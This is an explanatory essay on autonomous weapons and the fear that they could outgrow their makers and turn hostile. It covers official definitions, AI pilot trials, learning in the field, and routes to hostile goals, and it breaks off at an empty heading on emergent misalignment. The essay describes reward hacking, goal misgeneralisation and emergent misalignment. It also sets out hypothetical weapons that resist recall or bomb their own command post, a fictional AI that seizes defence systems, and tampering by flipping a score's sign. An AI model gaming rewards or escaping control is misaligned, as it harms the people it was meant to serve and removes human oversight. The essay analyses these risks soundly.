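# Autonomous weapons that outgrow their designers and turn hostile: the long-term danger and how it compares with today's

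## What autonomous weapons are and what the long-term fear claims

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and some armies now launch drones that pick their own targets. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years. Most of that debate concerns current or near-term harm, such as civilian deaths, attacks for which nobody is held responsible, and wars that escalate faster than people can follow. Some researchers also fear that a weapon could eventually become more capable than the people who built it, pursue goals that set it against its own side, and resist attempts to stop it.

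### Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous

An automatic weapon responds to its sensors according to fixed rules. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, for example, fires when its radar detects an approaching missile or aircraft. In *Potential and Peril*, a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, the weapons researcher Heather Roff described sophisticated automatic weapons as incapable of learning or changing their goals. She used "autonomous" for weapons that could do both to a limited degree while deployed.

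Most governments and campaigners use "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" to describe who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. One example is the acoustic homing torpedo, which dates back to the Second World War, as Maas, Matteucci and Cooke note in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. The crew picks a ship, and the torpedo steers itself towards the noise of the propellers. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives onto the transmitter. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

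A weapon can therefore be both automatic and autonomous. The Phalanx is both, because it follows fixed rules and selects the missile it fires at. Autonomy in this military sense requires almost no intelligence, which is one reason people debating present weapons and people debating future AI often misunderstand each other.

Engineers and campaigners also describe the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only when a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after launch. According to Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, and "on the loop" is closest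 to its operator-supervised autonomous class. The fit is loose because a person chooses a homing torpedo's target, but nobody may be able to call the torpedo back after launch. A supervisor with two seconds to override a gun also counts as on the loop, despite having little real control.

The US military expects to move along this range, from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring". The shift is described in its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

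### Two official definitions

The most widely quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive classes a weapon system as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" once someone has activated it. Operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override, also count. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

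Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous. Homing munitions that lock on after launch are semi-autonomous only if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The same torpedo could therefore fall into either class, depending on how a captain fires it.

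The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, after which it may operate autonomously. The requirement therefore does not guarantee a human in the loop, although readers often assume it does. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt.

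This wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The revised text was still unreleased in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency report that drew on the Washington Post. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

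Britain adopted a much stricter definition in 2011. In a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for a system that understands higher-level intent and direction and can choose among courses of action to achieve what its commander wants. A system that followed preset rules to a predictable result was only "automated", however sophisticated it was. The ministry then thought that truly AI-based systems were five to 15 years away. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments, and British ministers now use language closer to the American definition. In December 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard called for human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

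Applied to the same machines, the two definitions give opposite answers.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the particular target | US directive, 2023 | UK doctrine, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | The crew | Semi-autonomous | Automated |
| Phalanx gun | The machine, under supervision | Autonomous | Automated |
| Harpy drone | The machine | Arguably autonomous | Automated |
| A machine that works out for itself how to fulfil a commander's intent | The machine | Autonomous | Autonomous |

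Autonomous weapons have existed for decades under the American definition, but even the Harpy does not qualify under the British definition of 2011. This difference explains some of the disagreements about whether such weapons exist. In 2017 the roboticist Ronald Arkin cited the Phalanx and the Harpy as weapons with limited autonomy, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, held that no fully autonomous weapon was yet in use. The Harpy's manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, as the Congressional Research Service has noted, but the UN talks exclude existing weapons, so a state can own Harpies and still discuss autonomous weapons as a future technology. China has proposed its own criterion, that the weapon "evolves" beyond human expectations, and 168 countries reached a preliminary agreement on a definition in September 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *Robots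 asesinos sin líneas rojas*. It is becoming harder to argue that autonomous weapons do not yet exist. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, with AI identifying the targets.

Even under a precise definition, a weapon's classification can depend on what it is permitted to do as well as what it can do. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision. In practice, the operator still decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A change of orders would change the drone's classification, perhaps without any change to the machine.

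### What it means for a machine to have a goal

The long-term fear is about goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal, following cognitive science, as an internal representation of the state of the world that an action is meant to produce. In other words, the system represents an outcome and picks its actions according to whether they lead there. The practical sign of a goal is that the system finds another route when someone blocks the first. A system can have a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness. A drone that replans its flight around a new air-defence battery to reach the same bridge easily qualifies, while a thermostat barely does, since it only follows a rule linking temperature to a switch.

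Adewumi and colleagues also use an older scale with three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level a system achieves objectives that people have set, at the middle level it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the highest it develops objectives of its own. They hold that weapons at the middle level, without responsible human oversight, are already enough for an existential threat. That conclusion seems hasty. A weapon that adapts well may kill the wrong people, but a threat to humanity also requires a very large number of weapons and a failure of everyone else to respond, and neither follows from adaptability.

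Three kinds of bad goal are easy to confuse. Suppose an air force trains a swarm of drones to destroy enemy radars by rewarding the software for every transmitter it knocks out.

- A **misaligned** goal is one that the designers or operators did not intend. The software may have learned to destroy transmitters in general, and so attack an unmanned weather radar that nobody wanted to hit.
- A **hostile** goal is one whose pursuit involves harming the weapon's own side or people it was meant to spare. If the software treats a recall order as an obstacle to knocking out more transmitters, and bombs the command post that sends the order, its goal has become hostile.
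- **Malice** is harm wanted for its own sake. The swarm would have to attack the command post because the crew's deaths were themselves what it was after.

The long-term fear is that autonomous weapons will turn hostile, which does not require malice. Films tend to show malicious machines, which makes the idea easy to dismiss, but people in a command post under attack are in just as much danger if the software bears them no ill will. When experts discuss malice, they usually mean human malice. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, speaking to Communications of the ACM, distinguished systems designed with malicious intent from those that are badly made.

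### The fear as five claims

Stated in full, the scenario needs five things to be true together.

1. **Capability.** The weapon comes to exceed its designers' abilities in the things that matter for a fight, such as planning, deception or breaking into computers.
2. **Hostility.** It acquires a goal whose pursuit harms its own side or people it was meant to spare.
3. **Failed recall.** Its operators cannot call it back, correct it or switch it off.
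4. **Force.** It commands enough armed machines, or a destructive enough weapon, to cause a catastrophe.
5. **No rescue.** Nobody else stops it in time, whether by shooting it down, jamming it, cutting off its fuel and ammunition, or simply waiting for its batteries to run flat.

An autonomous weapon that no longer responds to recall commands may still be stopped by other limits, such as its power supply. A drone that ignores its operator, for example, may run out of power and crash forty minutes later.

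Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that causes at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose one million as a middle course because, under an influential earlier definition, 10 million deaths would qualify and 10,000 might not, but the range between was unsettled. By their measure, a swarm that destroyed a town would be an atrocity but not a global catastrophe.

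All five claims must hold, so the chance of the whole scenario is the probability of the capability claim, times the probability of hostility given that capability, and so on down the list. If each probability is 50 percent, the result is about 3 percent. The calculation is easy to misuse because the claims affect one another's probability. A weapon that outplans its designers is more likely to get round their off switch, and one that can break into computers may also gain command of other machines. Someone who gave the first two claims 50 percent each, and each of the other three 80 percent if the earlier ones held, would arrive at about 13 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but the estimate depends heavily on how far the later claims follow from the earlier ones, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

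All this assumes that the hostile AI is in the weapon. It could also run in the command software, or on a computer with no military role, and send orders to ordinary drones. The claims about capability and hostility would then apply to that AI, and the weapon itself could be as simple as a Phalanx. Recall would also fail for a different reason. The weapons would obey every order they received, but the rightful commanders would have lost the channel for sending orders. Only the claims about force and rescue would stay the same.

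Official definitions fit this version badly. Directive 3000.09 calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering in the weapons themselves, but it does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. It does so for military reasons, but the change would bring at least part of this second version within the rules.

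### Where the idea came from

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had made most of the argument by 1960. In an article in *Science*, he rejected the view that a machine can never surpass its maker, citing a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer. He warned that people act too slowly to correct a fast machine once it has started, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For example, a machine trained on war games, with victory scored in points, might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener thus described how a machine could outperform its makers, act against their interests and be impossible to stop in time, all without malice.

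The Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem imagined this danger arising through evolution. In *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship's crew finds a planet ruled by clouds of tiny machines, descended from robots that fought one another for ages after their builders died. The clouds are lethal even though each machine is nearly mindless. In *Peace on Earth* (1987), the great powers move their arms race to the Moon and leave the weapons there to develop unsupervised, until no government knows what they have become. Both stories are fiction and don't prove the danger is real, but Lem saw that competition among machines could produce something dangerous that no one had designed.

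The open letters that made autonomous weapons a public issue were about arms races and misuse by people, not weapons turning on their makers by themselves. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its signatories feared an arms race that would make the weapons cheap and plentiful, and so put them in the hands of terrorists, dictators and warlords. Adewumi and colleagues count more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers and 27,800 other people who have signed such a letter. In 2017 the heads of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN with similar concerns and added that hackers might repurpose the weapons.

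Maas and colleagues found that research on global catastrophic risk had, with a few exceptions, paid relatively little attention to military uses of AI. It concentrated on future general-purpose systems from civilian laboratories. When researchers in the field did study military technology, they mostly looked for analogies, such as what the history of nuclear arms control could teach about governing AI, and left aside whether armed AI systems might themselves cause a catastrophe.

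## How a weapon could become more capable than the people who built it

The long-term fear rests on the claim that a weapon could become more capable than its designers, which can mean three different things. The weapon may be better than people at one task, as a calculator is at arithmetic. It may do things nobody planned, such as using a tactic its engineers never thought of. Or it may be more intelligent in general, and out-think its makers at planning, persuasion, engineering and whatever else a conflict requires. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, and an early example was the draughts program that impressed Norbert Wiener. The fear depends on something close to general superiority, or at least superiority in the skills that decide a fight.

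Developers could build a weapon more capable than themselves, or move closer to building one, in four ways. They can train a weapon's software in simulation, let it keep learning in the field, put a general-purpose AI model into the weapon or its headquarters, or have AI write the software for the next weapon.

### Training in simulation

The best-known AI pilots learned by reinforcement learning. The software flies a simulated aircraft many times, gaining points for a hit, for example, and losing them for a crash, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. In self-play, its opponent is a copy of itself that improves as it does, so its skill isn't limited by that of a human teacher. Engineers write the simulator and the scoring rule but not the tactics, and they don't need to know how to fly. Practice is also fast. According to Breaking Defense, an executive at the German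 defence company Helsing estimated that its agent had flown the equivalent of 50 pilot-years in a few hours.

An AI agent trained this way had its first famous win over a fighter pilot in August 2020, in the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams spend less than a year teaching AI agents to dogfight in simulated F-16s. The agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The officer in charge spoke of consistent wins "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). One big limit was the agent's perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school pointed this out but still called the agent's aim "superhuman".

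The next step was a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A VISTA, with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA (2023) acknowledged that its first AI flights, though free of major trouble, differed in some ways from the simulations. Later in 2023, AI agents flew it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, a first according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The safety pilots never had to take over, but the Air Force would not say who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

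A flight in May 2024 gave a better indication. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while AI flew it against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024) reports that he called it "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Fortune (2024) reported that week that some versions were already beating human pilots, and engineers were feeding data from each flight back into the simulator for more training. The result was closer to a draw than the 5–0 win in simulation in 2020, but the comparison is loose because the agents and pilots were different.

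By September 2026 such mock dogfights were routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and developers had turned to combat beyond visual range. In such combat a pilot relies on sensors and must decide how to respond to an enemy whose position and intentions are uncertain. Helsing (2025) announced in June of that year that its self-play agent, Centaur, had flown a Swedish Gripen E fighter against another Gripen and told the pilot when to fire. Saab, the Gripen's maker, has since flown its own agent, also trained in simulation, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

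The X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, guided by an infrared sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had typically used simulated targets. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is noisy and often incomplete. These flights therefore removed part of the advantage that Heron's agent had.

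The newest tests involve the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside American fighters. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot took control of one in flight in early October 2026. On October 26 several flew as a group and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. These were demonstrations rather than scored contests, so they don't show whether AI beats good pilots at long range. In a July announcement by DARPA (2026), the general running the agency's programme said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in real war.

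Drone racing provides a clearer example of a machine beating people. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone from Delft University of Technology that knocked three human world champions out of a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its best time over two laps was under 17 seconds. In other heats of the knockout, two of the champions had best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. The comparison is incomplete, because the results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in their heats against the drone, or for the drone in the final.

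The network that steered the Delft drone had three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with about ten thousand adjustable numbers in total, and ran 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller. A separate small computer handled the camera images. So a machine can beat the world's best people at one task with very little computing power. It can also do badly at a closely related one. When four drones raced at once, the Delft drone came third because it had no way to avoid collisions.

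Simulation can also produce unplanned behaviour. Maas and colleagues point out that learning systems often reach their stated targets in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. Unplanned behaviour can also be useful. On the Delft drone's fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from its engineers' model by more than 30 percent, yet it still flew stably. Its designers had trained it on varied conditions in the hope that it would cope with such differences, but the same ability means that no designer can list everything a trained system can do. Surprises that arise in simulation at least appear before anyone deploys the weapon, so testers have a chance to catch them.

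### Learning in the field

Heather Roff classed weapons that can change their sub-goals as autonomous rather than automatic, and called the simplest of them limited-learning weapons. A limited-learning drone sent to close a harbour might discover that hitting tugboats works better than hitting warships, and switch targets while still pursuing the commander's goal. According to Communications of the ACM, Roff wanted states to regulate sophisticated automatic weapons and to ban limited-learning weapons and anything more advanced, because of the danger to civilians, the risk of escalation and the likelihood of an arms race.

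Engineers call the underlying technique continual learning. Developers train most AI systems on a fixed body of data, then stop updating them. A continual learner keeps updating itself with data it collects after deployment. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certification loses much of its meaning for such a weapon. A simple calculation supports her argument.

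Suppose testers want to know how often a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank. They run 3,000 independent trials and see no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times), so the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. That confidence holds only if combat resembles the trials and the software stays the same. Combat tends to differ from trials for every weapon, but a drone that learns also changes its own software. After an update it may respond differently to the same lorry, and nobody has tested the new version 3,000 times. The new version may well be better, but the earlier trials are no evidence either way unless somebody can show that the update was too small or too confined to matter.

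War makes this worse in two ways. The enemy supplies much of the data, and can use camouflage, decoys and jamming to distort what a weapon learns, as Areej notes. And if a thousand drones each learn from their own missions, they soon become a thousand slightly different weapons, all covered by one certificate.

The obvious remedy is to test again after every update, and Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. A drone could hardly be retested between shots, so the rule favours updates made on the ground. UA.News reported that Shield AI expects the US Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Only a simulator could run thousands of trials by morning, and simulators predict some things better than others. In the Delft project, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated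 crash rates, which matter most for a safety certificate, were less accurate because the simulator did not model the drone's vision errors.

Continual learning could therefore plausibly produce behaviour nobody planned, but it is much less likely to produce general intelligence. A recognition program that learns from a month of combat gets better or worse at recognition, and there is no obvious way for it to learn strategy.

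### China's "evolution" criterion

One government has put this kind of learning into a proposed ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

1. **Lethality**: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. **Autonomy**: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
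3. **Impossibility of termination**: once it starts, nobody has a way to stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing**: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution**: by interacting with its environment it can learn autonomously and "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China suggested a treaty against weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time.

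The fifth criterion comes closer to the long-term fear than anything in the American directive's definitions, but it is much weaker because the ban would cover only weapons that met all five criteria. A weapon that learned far beyond its makers' expectations but still had a working off switch would be allowed. So would an unstoppable one that attacked only tanks. An army would probably not want a weapon that met all five criteria, so the ban's supporters would give up almost nothing. The fifth criterion also does not specify whose expectations count, and China itself encouraged more specific criteria for evolution.

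China had already set out the same five traits in 2018, as Lawfare noted. According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), China called that April for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, and its air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026), Gerald Mako found that China had kept the threshold of all five traits through the 2025 talks. China supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. Mako saw no reason to expect a marked change and thought the threshold left room for many weapons that China is developing.

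### A general-purpose model in the weapon or the headquarters

If general intelligence reaches weapons, it will most likely come from outside the arms industry. As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work for long stretches as agents, alone or in large teams, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. They still fall short of good professionals at much ordinary work. But they already exceed the people who built them in several fields, and the abilities involved, such as programming and long-range planning, would matter in a conflict.

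*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a Marine Corps University Press article, argues that a general AI of this kind would soon escape military control. Zweibelson imagines an American system that begs for access to all defence systems on the grounds that only it can stop its Chinese rival. In 2030 it takes control of them, and the Chinese system attacks within 12 hours. The scenario is fictional and proves nothing, but the motive for handing over control is realistic. Kendall had reasoned in much the same way that machines will replace fighter pilots once they do the job better.

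Zweibelson's more serious argument is that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them. If a car's brakes fail, a mechanic can find the broken part, but nobody can point to the faulty number among a model's billions. Developers therefore learn what a model can do largely by trying it out, and may miss some of its abilities. This supports the claim about unplanned abilities, but it does not by itself show that a model would be uncontrollable, since people can switch off many machines they do not understand. Zweibelson also wrote that AI could outperform the smartest people only in narrow and often fragile tasks, which is no longer true.

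To install such a model, the developer would take a finished model, train it further on military material, connect it to sensors and maps, and give it tools for sending orders. Each connection would allow an ability that was harmless in a chat window to have physical effects. The further training can also have side effects, because teaching a model one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

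Freezing a general-purpose model does less to keep its behaviour from changing than freezing a racing drone's model would. A general-purpose model can pick up a new method from instructions or a few examples, and can keep notes from one mission to the next, while its internal numbers stay the same. Its behaviour in the tenth week of a war would depend partly on nine weeks of notes that no tester had seen. It is unclear whether that would count as "evolution" under the Chinese text.

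Such a model is more likely to run at a headquarters than on a weapon, because a command centre has room for large computers. AI already speeds up the work there. The US military claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, with help from AI-assisted systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That is more than any staff could examine closely in a day. This shows that AI can work faster than commanders, but not that it can make better plans than they do.

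### AI that writes the next weapon's software

The last route is indirect. Today's AI writes code, simulators and scoring rules for a future weapon, engineers test the result, and a better AI then does the same for the next one. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the first step would not require a breakthrough. The weapon's nominal designers would understand a little less of it each time, and Zweibelson expects that the code would eventually become incomprehensible to them.

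AI pilots require a lot of software. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Lockheed Martin now has a tool called Supermassive for generating AI agents, and says it sped up work on the 2026 intercept tests, where integrating and ground-testing the agents took three months. The company has not described how the tool works, so it is weak evidence that AI is writing weapon software, but it does show that a contractor sees value in automating the production of AI pilots.

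Test flights slow this loop down because faster coding doesn't shorten them, so developers will be tempted to skip some. If AI wrote the simulator and the tests as well as the weapon's software, the same mistake could appear in all three and go unnoticed until combat.

### What holds weapons back

On-board computing is the firmest limit. The Delft drone's camera computer, an Nvidia Orin NX, has at most 16 gigabytes of memory. Even if developers stored each of a model's numbers in half a byte, that memory could hold only about 32 billion of them, leaving no room for the camera's data. A model with a trillion numbers would need about 500 gigabytes, plus enough electricity and cooling to run at a useful speed. A ship or a large aircraft could carry that, but a small drone could not. The limit loosens as chips improve and developers fit more ability into smaller models. A drone can also avoid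 it by using a model in a distant data centre over a radio link, as long as the link isn't jammed.

Military habits are a weaker limit. Armed forces want to know what a weapon will do, so they tend to favour fixed software and long trials. Maas and colleagues expected organisational and cultural resistance, difficult relations with private technology companies and the brittleness of early systems to slow adoption over the following decade. They added that a conspicuous accident could reduce enthusiasm further. The modified F-16s that DARPA began flying in 2026 are consistent with this caution, since the pilot can take back control from the AI with a switch. However, an army that is losing a war has reason to abandon these peacetime habits.

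The AI publicly known to run on fielded weapons is much less capable than the AI in data centres. Some drones in Ukraine have found and attacked targets with no link to an operator. Areej discusses two such attacks, from reports published in 2026, but stresses that neither involved AI adapting to battlefield data. Secret programmes may be more advanced. On the public evidence, fielded weapons outperform people at particular tasks, such as reacting to a missile, and may sometimes surprise their designers, but the systems that surpass their makers more broadly run in data centres.

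## How a weapon could come to have hostile goals

A weapon that outperforms its makers but pursues the goals they intended threatens only the enemy, so the long-term fear also requires the weapon to acquire a hostile goal. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways any AI system could become dangerous by cause (people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the system's environment or the system changing itself) and by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment. He thought the version familiar from films, in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) later adapted his scheme to classify nearly 1,500 risks from other researchers' lists.

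The main routes to a hostile weapon involve either purpose or mistake.

| Route | Cause | What goes in | What comes out | Malice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility built in by people | Purpose | A designer's or saboteur's choice of victims | A weapon that attacks those victims | In the people |
| Tampering by an enemy | Purpose | Altered code or false data | A weapon that attacks its own side | In the people |
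| Reward hacking | Mistake | A score that measures the real aim badly | Behaviour that raises the score and defeats the aim | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Mistake | Training situations that are too alike | A goal that fits the training but not the war | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Mistake | Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour | Bad behaviour in unrelated situations | Sometimes resembles it |
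| Spite | Mistake | Contests in which one side's loss is the other's gain | A preference for the other side's loss | Yes |

Yampolskiy's other two causes matter less for weapons. His example of an environmental cause is a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a computer's memory, perhaps the bit that keeps the system friendly. He considered this highly unlikely, and a random change would break a weapon far more often than it would give it a workable new goal. The other cause is systems that change themselves, by which he mainly meant AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent. A weapon that learns in the field also changes itself, but it can go wrong through the same mistakes as one that learns in a simulator.

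### Hostility that people put there

Yampolskiy considered deliberate design the most serious danger, partly because a malevolent designer can build in all the other faults as well. His main examples were robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons, though he admitted that it is hard to tell a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon. The difference matters for the long-term fear, because when a dictator's drones massacre a crowd on his orders, the malice is his and the drones are still obeying him. Deliberate design leads a weapon to turn on its own side only if someone other than its commander shapes its goals.

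That person could be an insider, and Yampolskiy mentions programmers, testers and even janitors with access to unfinished software. It could also be an enemy who breaks in after deployment. His simplest example of tampering is a flipped sign, which would make an AI built to cure cancer try to cause as many cases as possible.

Suppose a drone's planning software scores each possible attack by adding one point for every enemy vehicle destroyed and subtracting ten for every friendly one. If a hacker reverses the signs, the drone gains ten points for each friendly vehicle it destroys and loses one for each enemy vehicle, so it attacks its own side. The software still picks the attack with the highest score, without any malice.

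Flipping the sign of the score works only on software that uses the score while it runs. The network that steered the Delft racing drone used its score only during training, so a flipped sign would change nothing until somebody retrained it. In a drone that does use its score in flight, the flip would also turn any penalty for crashing into a reward, and the drone might well fly straight into the ground. A competent attacker would more likely edit the list that marks which vehicles are friendly. The drone would then have the same goal but false information, and its own side would be no safer.

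### Reward hacking and the gunfire example

A weapon can also learn a bad goal when everyone involved means well. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI pilots, the score is a stand-in for what the designers want. An AI can get a high score without doing what they want, which is called reward hacking. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race, because it scored more by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it kept crashing and catching fire.

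Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, pointed to a database of more than 70 such cases and judged the evidence for this kind of failure strong, although none of the cases had been catastrophic. In one experiment Hadshar cites, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than weaker ones, sometimes suddenly. Much better models still have this problem. Models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while citing those instructions in their written reasoning, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by MIRI, an American research institute that studies AI risk.

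*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how reward hacking and several related failures could occur in weapons. Colijn and Podar wrote the white paper in response to a draft text from the UN talks, because they think the draft puts too much trust in testing and human control. In their example of reward hacking, a military system has to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the gunfire its sensors detect. It starts attacking every source of loud noise, including construction sites and fireworks.

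Suppose the designers want fewer enemy fighters in an area. Microphones can't count fighters, so the designers use them to count shots and reward the weapon's software when the count falls. Destroying an enemy gun lowers the count. But if the microphones sometimes register a pneumatic drill as a shot, destroying a building site lowers it too. Because building sites don't return fire, the software learns to prefer them as targets. Its goal is now hostile, since pursuing it kills people whom the operators meant to spare, but it involves no malice.

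The weapon could also attack its own side, which fires guns too, because silencing a friendly platoon would lower the count just as silencing an enemy one would. But many other hacks would be harmless. The software might learn to fly only where nobody is fighting, or to wreck its own microphones. A weapon that did this would be useless, and its owners would probably notice and withdraw it.

Colijn and Podar describe the system as interpreting the noises as potential threats, which blurs the difference between misidentifying a sound and learning the wrong goal. Better sensors could fix a weapon that mistakes fireworks for gunfire, but a weapon that has learned to maximise a badly designed score might recognise the building site perfectly and bomb it anyway, because doing so earns points. Software that nobody updates in the field receives no rewards there, so it could learn this behaviour only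 in a simulator that included building sites and misclassified their noise as a threat, where testers would have a chance to catch it. A weapon that kept learning in combat could learn it with no testers there to notice.

The examples in the white paper are invented, each labeled "Scenario", and Colijn and Podar ran no experiments. Invented cases aren't enough to support their conclusion that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons. A test team could still use the cases by building each one in a simulator to see what a real system does.

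### Goals that fit only the training

Suppose the simulator contains no building sites or fireworks, so every loud noise in it is enemy gunfire. Software that has learned to silence the enemy will earn the same score as software that has learned to silence loud noises. Their behaviour will first differ when a town near the front sets off holiday fireworks, which only the second will try to silence. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which software learns a goal that fits the training situations but departs from the intended one in new situations. The score was adequate for everything in the simulator, but nothing there distinguished the two goals.

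Colijn and Podar's example is a surveillance drone that is meant to follow enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. This could happen if nearly every line of lorries in its training footage belonged to the enemy. Even three thousand successful trials wouldn't show what the drone would do when it met a Red Cross convoy if all the convoys in those trials were the enemy's.

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, it was much weaker for goal misgeneralisation than for reward hacking. The known examples of goal misgeneralisation were few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. Hadshar could not tell whether the evidence was weak because the problem was minor or because systems did not yet pursue goals consistently enough to show it.

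### Emergent misalignment

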